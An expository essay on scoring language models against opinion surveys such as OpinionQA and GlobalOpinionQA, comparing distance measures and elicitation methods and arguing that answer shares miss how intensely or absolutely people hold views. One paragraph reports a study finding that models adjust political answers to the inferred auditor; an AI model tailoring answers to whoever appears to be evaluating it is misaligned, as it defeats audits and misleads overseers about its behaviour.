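# Scoring language models against opinion surveys, and what the scores miss about how strongly people hold their views

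## Opinion shares, intensity and absolute commitments

Researchers score language models by asking them multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and measuring how closely their answers match the shares of respondents who chose each option. OpinionQA uses questions from polls in the United States, and GlobalOpinionQA uses questions from surveys in many countries. The scores depend only on the share of people who chose each option, so they don't measure how strongly those people hold their views.

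Suppose 60% of a country's adults say the law should not allow payment to people who give a kidney for transplant. Marist Poll (2016) found similar opposition among Americans, with 55% against legalising the sale of human organs for transplant and 33% in favour. One opponent may find the idea slightly distasteful and drop the objection if shown that payment would shorten the waiting list. Another may think that a part of the body must never have a price, and would still object if payment saved every patient on the list. Each adds one person to the 60%, so the poll result would be the same whether nearly all the opponents were of the first kind or nearly all were of the second.

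Some opponents of a policy change their minds when its benefits are large enough, and others do not. In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), Elias, Lacetera and Macis described a system of paid donation to 2,666 US residents and asked each of them to choose between it and the current unpaid system five times. The hypothetical number of additional transplants rose with each choice, from none to enough to meet the whole yearly demand. About 21% of respondents preferred the unpaid system every time. Roughly another 18% opposed the paid system at first but switched once the gain was large enough. A poll with a single yes/no question and no mention of any gain would have counted both groups as opponents. Even the 21% may include some people who would have switched for a further benefit, since the study offered none beyond a kidney for every patient.

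### Matching the shares

A population's *opinion distribution* on a question is the share of people who choose each answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from OpinionQA, a question about how much priority the US government should give to higher spending on education for the sake of future generations. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% chose "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% chose "a lower priority" and 3.9% thought the government should not do it.

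A language model has an opinion distribution in a weaker sense than a group of people does. It writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so every answer option has some probability of being chosen, and researchers can rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%, as shares of people do. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the same term for people and models, but it treats a model's answers as reflecting the views of the people who helped make the model, rather than opinions of the model's own.

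With two distributions over the same options, a researcher can compute a *match score*, a number for how close the model's distribution is to the population's. A model with a perfect score is as likely as the population to give any particular response to a given prompt. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this *distributional pluralism* with respect to that population. In the kidney case, such a model would answer no about 60 times in 100.

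Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism from two other aims, which are easily confused with it because all three concern disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the differences with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under *Overton pluralism*, named after the political term for the range of acceptable views, the model presents all the defensible positions: broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model follows a specified perspective, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first. Only distributional pluralism involves frequencies. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions.

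Sorensen and colleagues themselves saw two weaknesses in the aim. A model that reproduces proportions will often voice a common opinion even when that opinion is harmful. Someone also has to choose which population the model should match, which is awkward for a general-purpose chatbot with users everywhere. The kidney example shows a third weakness, because an observer cannot tell whether the people behind the 60% would ever give way, even though the population is settled and the proportions are right.

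### Side, extremity, intensity and refusal to trade

People can mean several things by a "strong" opinion. Suppose a town council wants to cut down the ten lime trees on the market square to make room for parking, and asks residents how many should go: none, a few, most or all. Anna answers "none". She seldom thinks about the trees but is fairly sure of her view, and she would accept losing them if the parking fees paid for a new clinic.

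Four of her neighbours each differ from her in a single respect.

- Ben answers "all". He cares about the matter as little as Anna does, is about as sure, and would also give way for a clinic. He differs only in the *side* he takes.
- Carla answers "a few". She is on Anna's side, since she wants most of the trees to stay, and she is otherwise like Anna. She differs in *extremity*, which is how near the end of the answer scale the chosen option lies.
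- Dov answers "none", as Anna does, but nothing else in the town matters to him as much. He goes to every council meeting about the trees. It would take more than one clinic to move him, though a large enough offer would. He differs in *intensity*, which is how strongly a person holds a view.
- Eva answers "none" too. She thinks about the trees no more than Anna does and is no surer of her view. But the town planted them in memory of its war dead, and she would not have them felled for a clinic or for anything else. She differs in her *refusal to trade*.

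The council's tally would show Ben and Carla as different from Anna. It would show Dov and Eva as identical to her.

Many published polls report which side people take but not how strongly they hold their views. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, based on a May 2026 survey, gives the shares of Americans who consider each of 20 behaviours morally acceptable or morally wrong. For abortion, 49% say acceptable and 41% say wrong. Readers may suspect that many people on both sides would not change their position on abortion under any circumstances, and that fewer would be so firm about gambling, but that suspicion comes from what they already know about American politics rather than from the percentages.

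Extremity is the easiest of the four to mistake for intensity, partly because of how survey designers label their scales. A respondent who ticks "strongly disagree" has chosen an end point. They may feel strongly, as the label suggests, or they may simply think the claim is plainly false and never think of it again. The education question shows the difference better because its options describe what the government should do, not how the respondent feels. Someone who answers that the government should not raise spending at all has taken the most extreme position available, perhaps after five seconds' thought. A yes/no question cannot measure extremity, because both options are end points.

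Intensity can be measured in several ways: how important a view is to its holder, how certain they are of it, how far they hold it with *moral conviction* (the sense that it rests on fundamental right and wrong), and what they would give up for it. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, a psychological study of attitudes to same-sex marriage, gun control and capital punishment, had participants rate importance, certainty and moral conviction in separate questions. Separate questions are useful because people can be certain of something that hardly matters to them, and often care a great deal about a question on which they remain unsure.

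Eva's attitude to the trees is what psychologists call a *protected value*, one that its holder says nobody may trade for any benefit. Baron and Spranca set out the idea in *Protected Values* (1997). In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner say that the holder rejects the exchange no matter how small the sacrifice or how large the benefit. Such values are also called *sacred values*. Tetlock and his co-workers, quoted by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely significant, and so refuses even to compare with worldly goods such as money.

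How a protected value relates to intensity depends on how intensity is measured. If intensity means how much a person would give up for a value, a protected value is at the top of the scale, because there is no limit to what the person would give up. If it means importance or certainty, a protected value can be anywhere on the scale, so Eva can resemble Anna on both measures and still refuse the clinic. A person may go for years without thinking about whether doctors should take organs from dying patients without consent, but refuse to discuss any benefit that might justify it when asked.

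Infinite values are also hard to combine with finite ones. Baron and Leshner give the example of a researcher who wants the average amount that people would pay in extra tax to save a forest. If one respondent puts an infinite value on the forest, the average is infinite, whatever everyone else answered. Dov's attachment to the lime trees could go into such an average as a large number, but Eva's would swamp the other answers. However, the definition concerns what people *say* they would refuse, and Baron and Leshner found that some of them back down when challenged.

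### Why researchers compare models with surveys

Much of the interest in scoring models against surveys comes from a worry about bias. A question such as whether abortion is wrong has no answer key, and Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response a model gives, even a refusal, conveys an opinion and can affect the user's beliefs. That opinion is hard to predict because the people who wrote the training text, the workers who rated the model's answers, and its designers all shape the model. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, fear that a model which favours some populations' views could spread a dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. Surveys are useful for checking this because experts have chosen the topics and tested the wording, the multiple-choice format suits a machine,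 and researchers can compare the model's answers with those of real people from many groups.

According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), when an audit finds that a model leans left, people often take this as evidence that its developers built their own politics into it. The paper also raises a problem familiar from polling, where respondents adjust their answers to the person asking. If a model adjusts its answers to who the auditor appears to be, the audit measures how the model responds to that auditor, not a fixed leaning of the model.

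Other researchers want to use the model in place of respondents. They prompt it with a description of a person, collect its answers, and repeat this for a whole population of descriptions. The answers form a "silicon sample". *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that researchers and firms now use these samples to estimate opinion, study markets and test questionnaires before giving them to real people. The practice is common enough in business that Esomar, a market-research body, has issued guidance for buyers of synthetic data. Jo imagines a more public use: a Californian voter asks a model how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure that nobody has polled in depth.

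*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) distinguishes three standards for a simulation, depending on its use. Filling in a particular respondent's missing answer requires the model to predict that respondent. Estimating the overall spread of opinion requires a simulated distribution with the right centre, width and shape. Studying how opinion varies with age or region requires the simulated data to preserve those relationships. A match score bears directly on the spread of opinion and much less on the other two. That may be nearly enough for the voter's forecast, since a ballot gives a reluctant no the same weight as an immovable one. But a government could not learn from the shares how many opponents of paid kidney donation would come to accept it if the waiting list shrank.

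The most ambitious reason for scoring a model against opinion surveys is to claim that it represents a population. Durmus and colleagues hope for AI systems that "represent and serve all people equitably", and Sorensen and colleagues hold that such systems should reflect the diversity of human values. Such a claim depends on what "represent" means. In a statistical sense, a model represents a population when its answers fall in the same proportions as the population's. Even that can mislead, as Wu and Bodhwani show with an example. Two groups are the same size, and one chooses an option 80% of the time while the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two groups still produces the correct overall figure of 50%.

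To represent people, in the ordinary sense, is to speak for them, which requires knowing more than how many hold each opinion. A union negotiator who knows that 60% of the members oppose night shifts, but not whether they would accept them for higher pay or strike rather than work any, cannot bargain for them. Distributional pluralism does not require a model to know such things. Santurkar and colleagues claim less for their scores than the word "represent" might suggest. They offer OpinionQA as a probe of how models behave, warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, and doubt that matching US opinion exactly would always be desirable.

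## How OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA compare a model with a survey

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA match scores are computed in the same basic steps. Researchers choose survey questions, calculate the share of respondents who gave each answer, obtain comparable shares from a model, measure the distance between the two sets of shares, and average over the questions. The datasets differ at several of these steps, most of all in how distance is measured, which can determine which of two models scores higher.

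### Questions and respondents

Santurkar and colleagues took the 1,498 questions in OpinionQA from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The polls cover topics including guns, driverless vehicles, race, privacy, family life and trust in science. Pew sent each poll to several thousand members of a standing panel, which it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses.

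The researchers changed the wording of the survey questions as little as they could for OpinionQA. Because a model receives each question on its own, they rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones and left out those that quoted the respondent's previous answer and asked for the reason behind it.

Durmus and colleagues assembled the larger dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a research project that gives the same questionnaire to at least 1,200 adults in each participating country.

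The next step turns individual answers into an opinion distribution. OpinionQA weights respondents because some kinds of people answer polls more readily than others. If people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 50% of respondents, each respondent without a degree counts as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. An option's share is the weight of the respondents who chose it, divided by the total weight of all respondents. Santurkar and colleagues compute these shares for the whole United States and for 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion, income and party. GlobalOpinionQA has one distribution per country and counts every respondent equally, dividing the number who chose an option by the number who answered the question. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a single distribution per country misses the variety of opinion within it.

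### Reading the model's shares

Both teams give the model a question with lettered options, end the prompt where the answer should begin, and use the probability of each letter coming next as the model's distribution over the options. The GlobalOpinionQA prompt ends with the first words of an answer and an open bracket, so that a letter is the natural continuation.

Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.42, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02. The remaining 0.40 is spread over everything else the model might have written. The researchers ignore that remainder and divide each letter's probability by the letters' total, 0.60, to get 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability their models put on the listed answers and accepted averages as low as about 30%, so for some models most of the probability was on other text.

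Pew also records refusals, which don't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". OpinionQA therefore drops them from both distributions and compares refusal rates separately. Respondents refused about 1.5% of the time. The 2023 models refused between just under 2% and 21% of the time, and the high rates came mostly from models not trained on human feedback.

A language model's answers can change with the order of the options and the layout of the prompt. Both teams shuffled the options and found that their main conclusions held. But *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell in which such scores could reverse entirely depending on the prompt's format and the questions selected.

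### Three distances

With two distributions over the same options, the researcher has to decide what counts as close. OpinionQA uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement of probability, counted in steps along the answer scale, that turns one distribution into the other. The options get the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in the order in which Pew lists them, and moving 10% of the probability by two steps costs 0.2. To compute the distance W, take the share at or below each option in both distributions, find the gap between the two, and add up the gaps. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, when everything has to travel from one end of the scale to the other. The score for one question is

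score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some questions list a hedging option such as "neither good nor bad" last, although it doesn't belong at the end of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues give it the mean of the other options' numbers, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" get 1, 2 and 1.5.

GlobalOpinionQA uses 1 minus the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which ignores the order of the options. Write p for the population's share of an option, q for the model's, and m for the average of the two. The distance is

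JS = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

where Σ means adding up over all the options. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure that also ignores order. *Total variation* is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, however far it moves:

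TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

They report the distance itself and don't subtract it from 1, so a lower figure is better.

Santurkar and colleagues explain their choice with an example. Everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", the first of four ordered options. One model always picks the second option, "a fair amount", and another always picks the last, "not at all". To match the survey, the first model's probability has to move one step, so its score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.667. The other's has to move three steps, so it scores 0. Total variation is 1 for both models, since all the probability has to move in either case. The Jensen–Shannon distance is also 1 for both, so GlobalOpinionQA's formula would give each a score of 0.

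Real surveys rarely produce such clear-cut cases, and the choice of distance has a subtler effect on them. On the education spending question, for example, 53.8% answered "a top priority", and 34.0%, 8.2% and 3.9% chose the weaker options. We can compare a model that always answers "a top priority" with one that gives each of the four options a quarter of the time.

| Survey answers | Model's answers | OpinionQA formula (higher is better) | GlobalOpinionQA formula (higher is better) | Total variation (lower is better) |
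|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "a great deal" | Always "a fair amount" | 0.667 | 0 | 1 |
| All "a great deal" | Always "not at all" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Education shares | Always "a top priority" | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Education shares | Each option 25% of the time | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

On the education question, OpinionQA's formula scores the model that always gives the most common answer above the model that guesses blindly. The other two measures reverse that ranking. OpinionQA's formula uses Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability must move between options to match the survey. Most of the people who didn't choose "a top priority" chose the option next to it, so the probability only has to move a short distance. Wasserstein distance therefore gives a small penalty to a model that puts everything on one popular option, provided that the other popular options are nearby.

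The table also shows why scores from the two datasets shouldn't be compared with each other. The same model, on the same question, gets 0.79 by one formula and 0.47 by the other. Even measures with similar names can give different values. Shankar and colleagues adapted OpinionQA's method to weighted Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, but used Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance. For the model that always answers "a top priority", the divergence is 0.28 and the distance is 0.53.

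### Do the options have an order?

Whether GlobalOpinionQA was right to ignore the order of answers depends on its questions. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) used Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA because its answers are ordered, but kept the Jensen–Shannon distance for GlobalOpinionQA because that dataset "often presents non-ordinal answer structures". Some of its questions do have unordered answers, such as one that asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Its options include "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation", which have no obvious place on a scale.

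But Durmus and colleagues introduce their dataset with two sample questions whose answers do have an order. One is about whether men make better business executives than women, and the other is about whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The answers to both run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, followed by "don't know". On questions like these, the Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order and so discards information that the survey collected. If everyone in a country strongly agreed that men make better executives, a model that always chose "agree" would score no better than one that always chose "strongly disagree".

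This is easy to fix, since Durmus and colleagues say their method works with any measure of similarity. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) score ordered questions with a Wasserstein-type distance and unordered ones with Jensen–Shannon, alongside the usual calculation. The same methods performed best either way in their study, but the choice might well matter when comparing models that differ mainly in how far off their wrong answers are.

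Numbering the options 1 to 4 lets OpinionQA use their order, but it also assumes that the steps between them are equal. On the education question, the step from "a top priority" to "an important, but not a top priority" is a matter of degree, while the step from "a lower priority" to "should not be done" goes from wanting something done to wanting nothing done. The formula treats both steps as the same size. It also places respondents who pick "neither" halfway along the scale, whether they have a considered middle view or no view at all.

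### Averaging over questions

The final score is the plain average over questions, so topics with more questions count for more. Santurkar and colleagues sorted their questions by subject and found four on abortion, 19 on immigration, 73 on guns and 113 on news and social media. A model could get all four abortion questions completely wrong and lose less than 0.003 from its overall score. To measure a model on one contentious subject, a researcher has to average that subject's questions separately, as Santurkar and colleagues also do.

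To put the average in context, they applied the same formula to pairs of human groups. Most of the models they tested matched the American public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the country as a whole than any of the models was.

### Asking the model in other ways

Besides taking a model's distribution from its option probabilities, a researcher can have the model answer many times and count the answers, or ask it what percentage of a group would choose each option. Meister and colleagues compared these methods, and their results changed how people interpret the earlier scores.

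They first told a model the probability that a coin would come up heads and instructed it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" should have matched the stated chances, but they were far off, even though the prompt contained the right answer. The model came much closer when it wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

Meister and colleagues found the same pattern with opinions when they asked five models to answer as members of particular groups. They used 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. For GPT-4, total variation from the real shares averaged 0.550 with option probabilities, 0.278 with a run of 30 answers and 0.229 with stated percentages. Giving every option the same share gets 0.363, so GPT-4's option probabilities were much worse than this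 baseline and its stated percentages were a good deal better.

Much of the trouble with option probabilities is that they concentrate on one or two answers. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's probabilities without changing which option was most likely, its distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273. Flattening did little to reduce the distance for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

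Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate how various groups had answered the OpinionQA and book questions. The workers averaged 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same material. The researchers don't find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of the other political party, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

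Asking a model for percentages doesn't always give the best score. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used OpinionQA's formula to score five models on 38 of its questions. Asking the same question five times and counting the answers gave an average score of 0.725, asking five paraphrases of it gave 0.752, and asking for percentages gave 0.835. But the smallest model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, scored lower with percentages (0.654) than with paraphrases (0.726). Asking for percentages is only useful if the model can estimate roughly how opinion is divided and express that in sensible numbers.

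Under distributional pluralism, a model should *give* each answer as often as the population does. A model can correctly state that 60% of people oppose paid kidney donation and still fail this test by answering "oppose" every time a user asks the question. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) put World Values Survey questions to three open models and compared the option with the highest stated percentage with the option the model was most likely to give as its answer. The two options differed on 37% of the questions.

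Their remedy is to mix the two distributions, weighted so that the model's own top answer almost always stays first. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture agreed with the model's top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, while total variation distance from the survey shares rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is a reasonable summary statistic, but users encounter it only if a developer builds a system that draws answers from it. For simulations, Meister and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of asking the model for the percentages and using an ordinary random number generator to pick the answers.

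The choice of method depends on what the score is for. Option probabilities and repeated sampling show how a model would answer, while stated percentages show what it can report about other people. An option probability of 0.99 means that the model would nearly always pick that answer, not that it holds the view strongly.

### Scores in 2023 and in 2026

The first published scores, now outdated, come from Santurkar and colleagues, who tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The newest, text-davinci-003, had among the lowest scores. It scored 0.705 when compared with Americans who call themselves moderates, while ada, a much smaller model with no training on human feedback, scored 0.822. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time.

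Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were lopsided too. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Asking in Russian did not bring its answers closer to Russian opinion overall. Instructing it to answer like a Russian brought them closer, but sometimes by caricaturing Russian views. For example, it then called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of Russians.

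More recent scores depend heavily on the method.

| Questions and formula | How researchers obtained the model's shares | Models | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, 100 contentious questions, OpinionQA formula | Option probabilities, answering as a group | Six, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.76–0.83 | Calculated from Liu and colleagues |
| World Values Survey, OpinionQA formula | Option probabilities, answering as a country | Three open models | 0.77–0.80 | Liu and colleagues |
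| World Values Survey, OpinionQA formula | Stated percentages, answering as a country | Three open models | 0.84–0.88 | Liu and colleagues |
| OpinionQA, 38 questions, OpinionQA formula | Stated percentages, no group named | Five, including Claude 3.5 | 0.65–0.92 | Kambhatla and colleagues |
| GlobalOpinionQA, its own formula | Option probabilities, country named | Four small open models | 0.58–0.68 | Calculated from Wu and colleagues |
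| GlobalOpinionQA, its own formula | Option probabilities, averaged over many invented perspectives | The same four | 0.71–0.73 | Calculated from Wu and colleagues |

Scores based on option probabilities show little sign of progress. When Santurkar and colleagues told their 2023 models which group to answer for, the models scored from about 0.73 to 0.87 on the six groups that Liu and colleagues also use. The comparison is rough because the earlier study used more questions and kept the best of three prompts for each, which favors the older models. Still, GPT-4.1, released two years later, had the lowest OpinionQA score of the six models Liu and colleagues tested, and its probabilities were the most concentrated. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, and option probabilities are available only where a developer chooses to release them.

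The higher scores mean little without a baseline. Liu and colleagues noticed that, by stated percentages, one open model matched Mongolia better than it matched 64 of the 66 countries and territories in the World Values Survey, although its training text contained almost no Mongolian. Mongolian opinion is spread almost evenly over the options, and so were the model's percentages. A blind guess that gives every option the same share scores 0.86 against Mongolia, 0.80 against the United States and 0.75 against Myanmar. The model scored 0.89, 0.89 and 0.77, so its answers reflected real knowledge of American opinion but hardly any of opinion in Mongolia or Myanmar.

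By the same standard, the scores of 0.77 to 0.80 from option probabilities are about what a model with no knowledge of the answers would get. Liu and colleagues also checked how close each model's top answer was to the most common answer in each country, and on that measure option probabilities did about as well as stated percentages. The models often pick out the popular answer but lose points because they assign it far too much probability.

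Wu and colleagues propose a method for GlobalOpinionQA that divides a country into demographic groups, has a model write several perspectives for each group, obtains option probabilities for each perspective, and averages them. Most of the gain on GlobalOpinionQA disappeared when each group had only one perspective, which suggests that the gain comes more from variety within groups than from the demographic labels. Training a model on real survey shares can do better, but less reliably. In the same study, an earlier method of that kind reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance to 0.217 with one model but left it at 0.539 with another.

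### A probe, not a benchmark to optimise

Santurkar and colleagues warn developers to treat OpinionQA as a probe and "*not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized*", partly because a model that matched some group's racist views would score higher for it. They also note that no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, so raising the score for one party lowers it for the other. A model that adapts to each user's group avoids that conflict, but may deepen polarisation by telling people what they already think. Finally, nobody had shown that a leaning in multiple-choice answers carries over to ordinary conversation.

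Researchers have optimised for these scores anyway. Zhao and colleagues trained an add-on model to predict how a group will answer from a few of its earlier answers. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a statistical correction that shifts the shares a model produces towards those found in real surveys. On OpinionQA, it raised the average score for repeated sampling from 0.725 to 0.891. The correction did not change the language model itself, so anyone chatting with it would have got the same answers as before.

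Jo also retrained a small Llama model on OpinionQA's survey shares. On questions held back from training, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. In a parallel experiment, Jo trained the same kind of model to reproduce the spread of answers on the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said. That model lost much of its ability to write creatively.

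## Why populations with equal shares get equal scores

Match scores use only a population's answer shares, so a model gets the same score against any two populations with the same shares. A larger survey, a better prompt or a better distance measure can't change this.

### Two countries, one score

Write p(a, s) for the share of a population that gives answer *a* and holds it with intensity *s*. Together these shares make up the *joint distribution*. The share for an answer alone is the sum of its shares at every level of intensity:

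p(a) = Σₛ p(a, s)

The formulas for OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and total variation take p(a) as their only information about the population. If some people come to hold their views more or less strongly but give the same answers, p(a) and the score stay the same.

Pollsters in two invented countries, X and Y, ask people whether the law should allow payment for kidneys. In each country, 60% oppose it and 40% favour it. Some opponents are absolute, meaning that no benefit would change their minds.

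| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, whatever the benefit | 10% | 50% |
| Opposed, but would give way for a large enough benefit | 50% | 10% |
| In favour | 40% | 40% |
| **Published result** | **60% opposed, 40% in favour** | **60% opposed, 40% in favour** |

A model that answers "oppose" 60% of the time scores 1.0 against both X and Y, by OpinionQA's formula and by GlobalOpinionQA's, and its total variation from each country is 0. Less accurate models also score the same against both countries. For example, one that answers "oppose" 75% of the time scores 0.85 against either country by OpinionQA's formula.

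Suppose the government shows that payment would end the waiting list, and every opponent who can be persuaded changes their mind. Opposition falls to 10% in X and to 50% in Y. If the model still answers "oppose" 60% of the time, it now scores 0.5 against X and 0.9 against Y. This difference could not be predicted from its earlier scores, which were 1.0 for both countries.

The absolute share for a view can't be larger than the share of people who hold the view at all. If only 4% of a country favoured a policy, at most 4% could hold that position as a protected value. This limit is useful for minority views, but with 60% opposed to paid donation, the absolute share could still be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

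Knowing how intensely the population as a whole holds its views isn't enough either. Suppose that every supporter of payment in X is absolute too, because they think people have an inviolable right to sell parts of their own bodies, while no supporter in Y is. Half of each country is then absolute, made up of 10% who are opponents and 40% who are supporters in X, and entirely of opponents in Y. A survey that reported answers in one table and intensity in another would show identical figures for the two countries, so telling them apart requires the joint distribution of answers and intensity. With 60% opposed and 50% absolute, absolute opponents can be anywhere from 10% of the population, as in X, to 50%, as in Y.

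Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two groups whose errors cancel out. The same arithmetic applies here, with levels of intensity in place of groups. Surveys routinely record age, sex and region, so a researcher who suspects cancelling errors can check the groups one by one, but there is often no data for checking a suspected difference in intensity.

OpinionQA's separate shares for 60 groups don't solve the problem. If young and old, religious and secular, rich and poor all split 60 to 40 in countries X and Y, then every group score is the same in both. Group scores help only where a difference in intensity comes with a difference in answers.

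X and Y are deliberately extreme, but milder cases are easy to find. Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022), based on a survey of 10,441 US adults, found that women and men gave fairly similar answers on whether abortion should be legal. Among women, 21% wanted it legal in all cases without exception and 68% wanted it legal in some cases and illegal in others, compared with 17% and 74% of men. But 40% of women said they had thought "a lot" about abortion, against 30% of men. Answer shares leave out this kind of difference, though having thought about a subject is not the same as holding a strong view on it.

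### Options that already express strength

A defender of match scores could reply that survey designers already account for strength of opinion in the answer options. A respondent can often choose "strongly agree" over "agree", or "illegal in all cases" over "illegal in most cases". If the absolute opponents have their own option, their share appears in p(a).

The reply is correct but limited. A survey question could offer people in X and Y three options: never allow payment whatever the benefit, allow it only for a large benefit, or allow it. If everyone answered as the earlier table describes, the shares would be 10%, 50% and 40% in X, and 50%, 10% and 40% in Y. A model that matched X perfectly would then score only 0.80 against Y by OpinionQA's formula. How well the reply works depends on how many questions have such options, and on whether the people who choose them really hold the views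 they describe.

Both datasets contain questions with strong or absolute options. The examples below, except for the last row, come from Santurkar et al. and Durmus et al.

| Source | Subject | Option | What choosing it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Limiting the number of Chinese students in the US | "Strongly oppose" | Strength of opposition |
| OpinionQA | Abortion | "There are no situations at all where abortion should be allowed" | A rule without exceptions |
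| OpinionQA | White people darkening their skin for a Halloween costume | "Never acceptable" | A rule without exceptions |
| OpinionQA | Abortion in the year 2050 | "Illegal with no exceptions" | A forecast |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Whether men make better business executives | "Agree strongly" | Agreement with a general claim |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Whether most people are better off in a free market | "Completely agree" | Agreement with a general claim |
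| GlobalOpinionQA | Sex between unmarried adults | "Morally unacceptable" | A moral judgement with no degrees |
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | Abortion, bribery, divorce and others | 1, "never justifiable" | A rule without exceptions |

The questions in the last row ask people to rate an action on a scale from 1 to 10, with "never justified" and "always justified" at the two ends. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a study of how language models represent cultural change, gives the wording of the questions on abortion and homosexuality. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) lists others on cheating on taxes, taking bribes, divorce and suicide. GlobalOpinionQA probably includes most of these questions, since it uses the same wave of the survey.

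The options in the table express different things. A pessimistic supporter of abortion rights could choose "Illegal with no exceptions", because the question asks what people expect the law to be in 2050. Someone who agrees strongly that men make better executives may simply be sure that the claim is true. The two-option abortion question is much better for finding absolute opponents, but its other answer covers everyone who would allow abortion in at least one situation, from people who would permit it only to save the woman's life to people who would never restrict it.

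Even a clear absolute option describes the scope of a rule, not what a person would accept for giving it up. A legislator may want abortion illegal in every case and still vote for a bill that permits some abortions in exchange for a ban on the rest. A doctor who would allow abortion only when the woman's life is in danger has to answer "illegal in most cases", but may refuse every offer to widen that exception. Such a doctor is more absolute than the legislator in terms of protected values, even though the four-option scale makes the legislator look more absolute.

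"Never justifiable" comes closer, because a large benefit is one thing that might justify an action. But people can also choose 1 because they think bribery is very bad and the ten-point scale goes no lower, and nobody has asked them whether they would accept a bribe that saved a hundred lives.

Some people who choose an absolute option don't mean it literally, even as a statement of which cases it covers. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on whether, and in what circumstances, abortion should be legal* reports that in a 2022 survey, 25% of adults first said abortion should be legal in all cases and 10% said it should be illegal in all cases. When asked whether there should be any exceptions, about a quarter of the first group and about a fifth of the second said yes, leaving 19% and 8% of adults who allowed none. The follow-up did not test whether this remaining 27% would accept an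 exception in return for something else.

The same survey's published totals don't show how much thought people with no-exceptions views had given abortion. Only 36% of adults had given it a lot of thought before taking part, and that group could include all of the 27% with no-exceptions views or none of them. Pew also found that 48% of adults think abortion is morally wrong in some circumstances where it should still be legal. A person's answer about the law is therefore a poor guide to how far they see abortion as a moral issue, which is one of the things researchers mean by intensity.

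The extremity of a view only partly indicates how strongly someone holds it, and psychologists measure the two separately. When a question has an absolute option, a match score can reflect some of the difference between X and Y. How much it reflects depends on how the distance measure treats that option.

### When the absolute answer disappears

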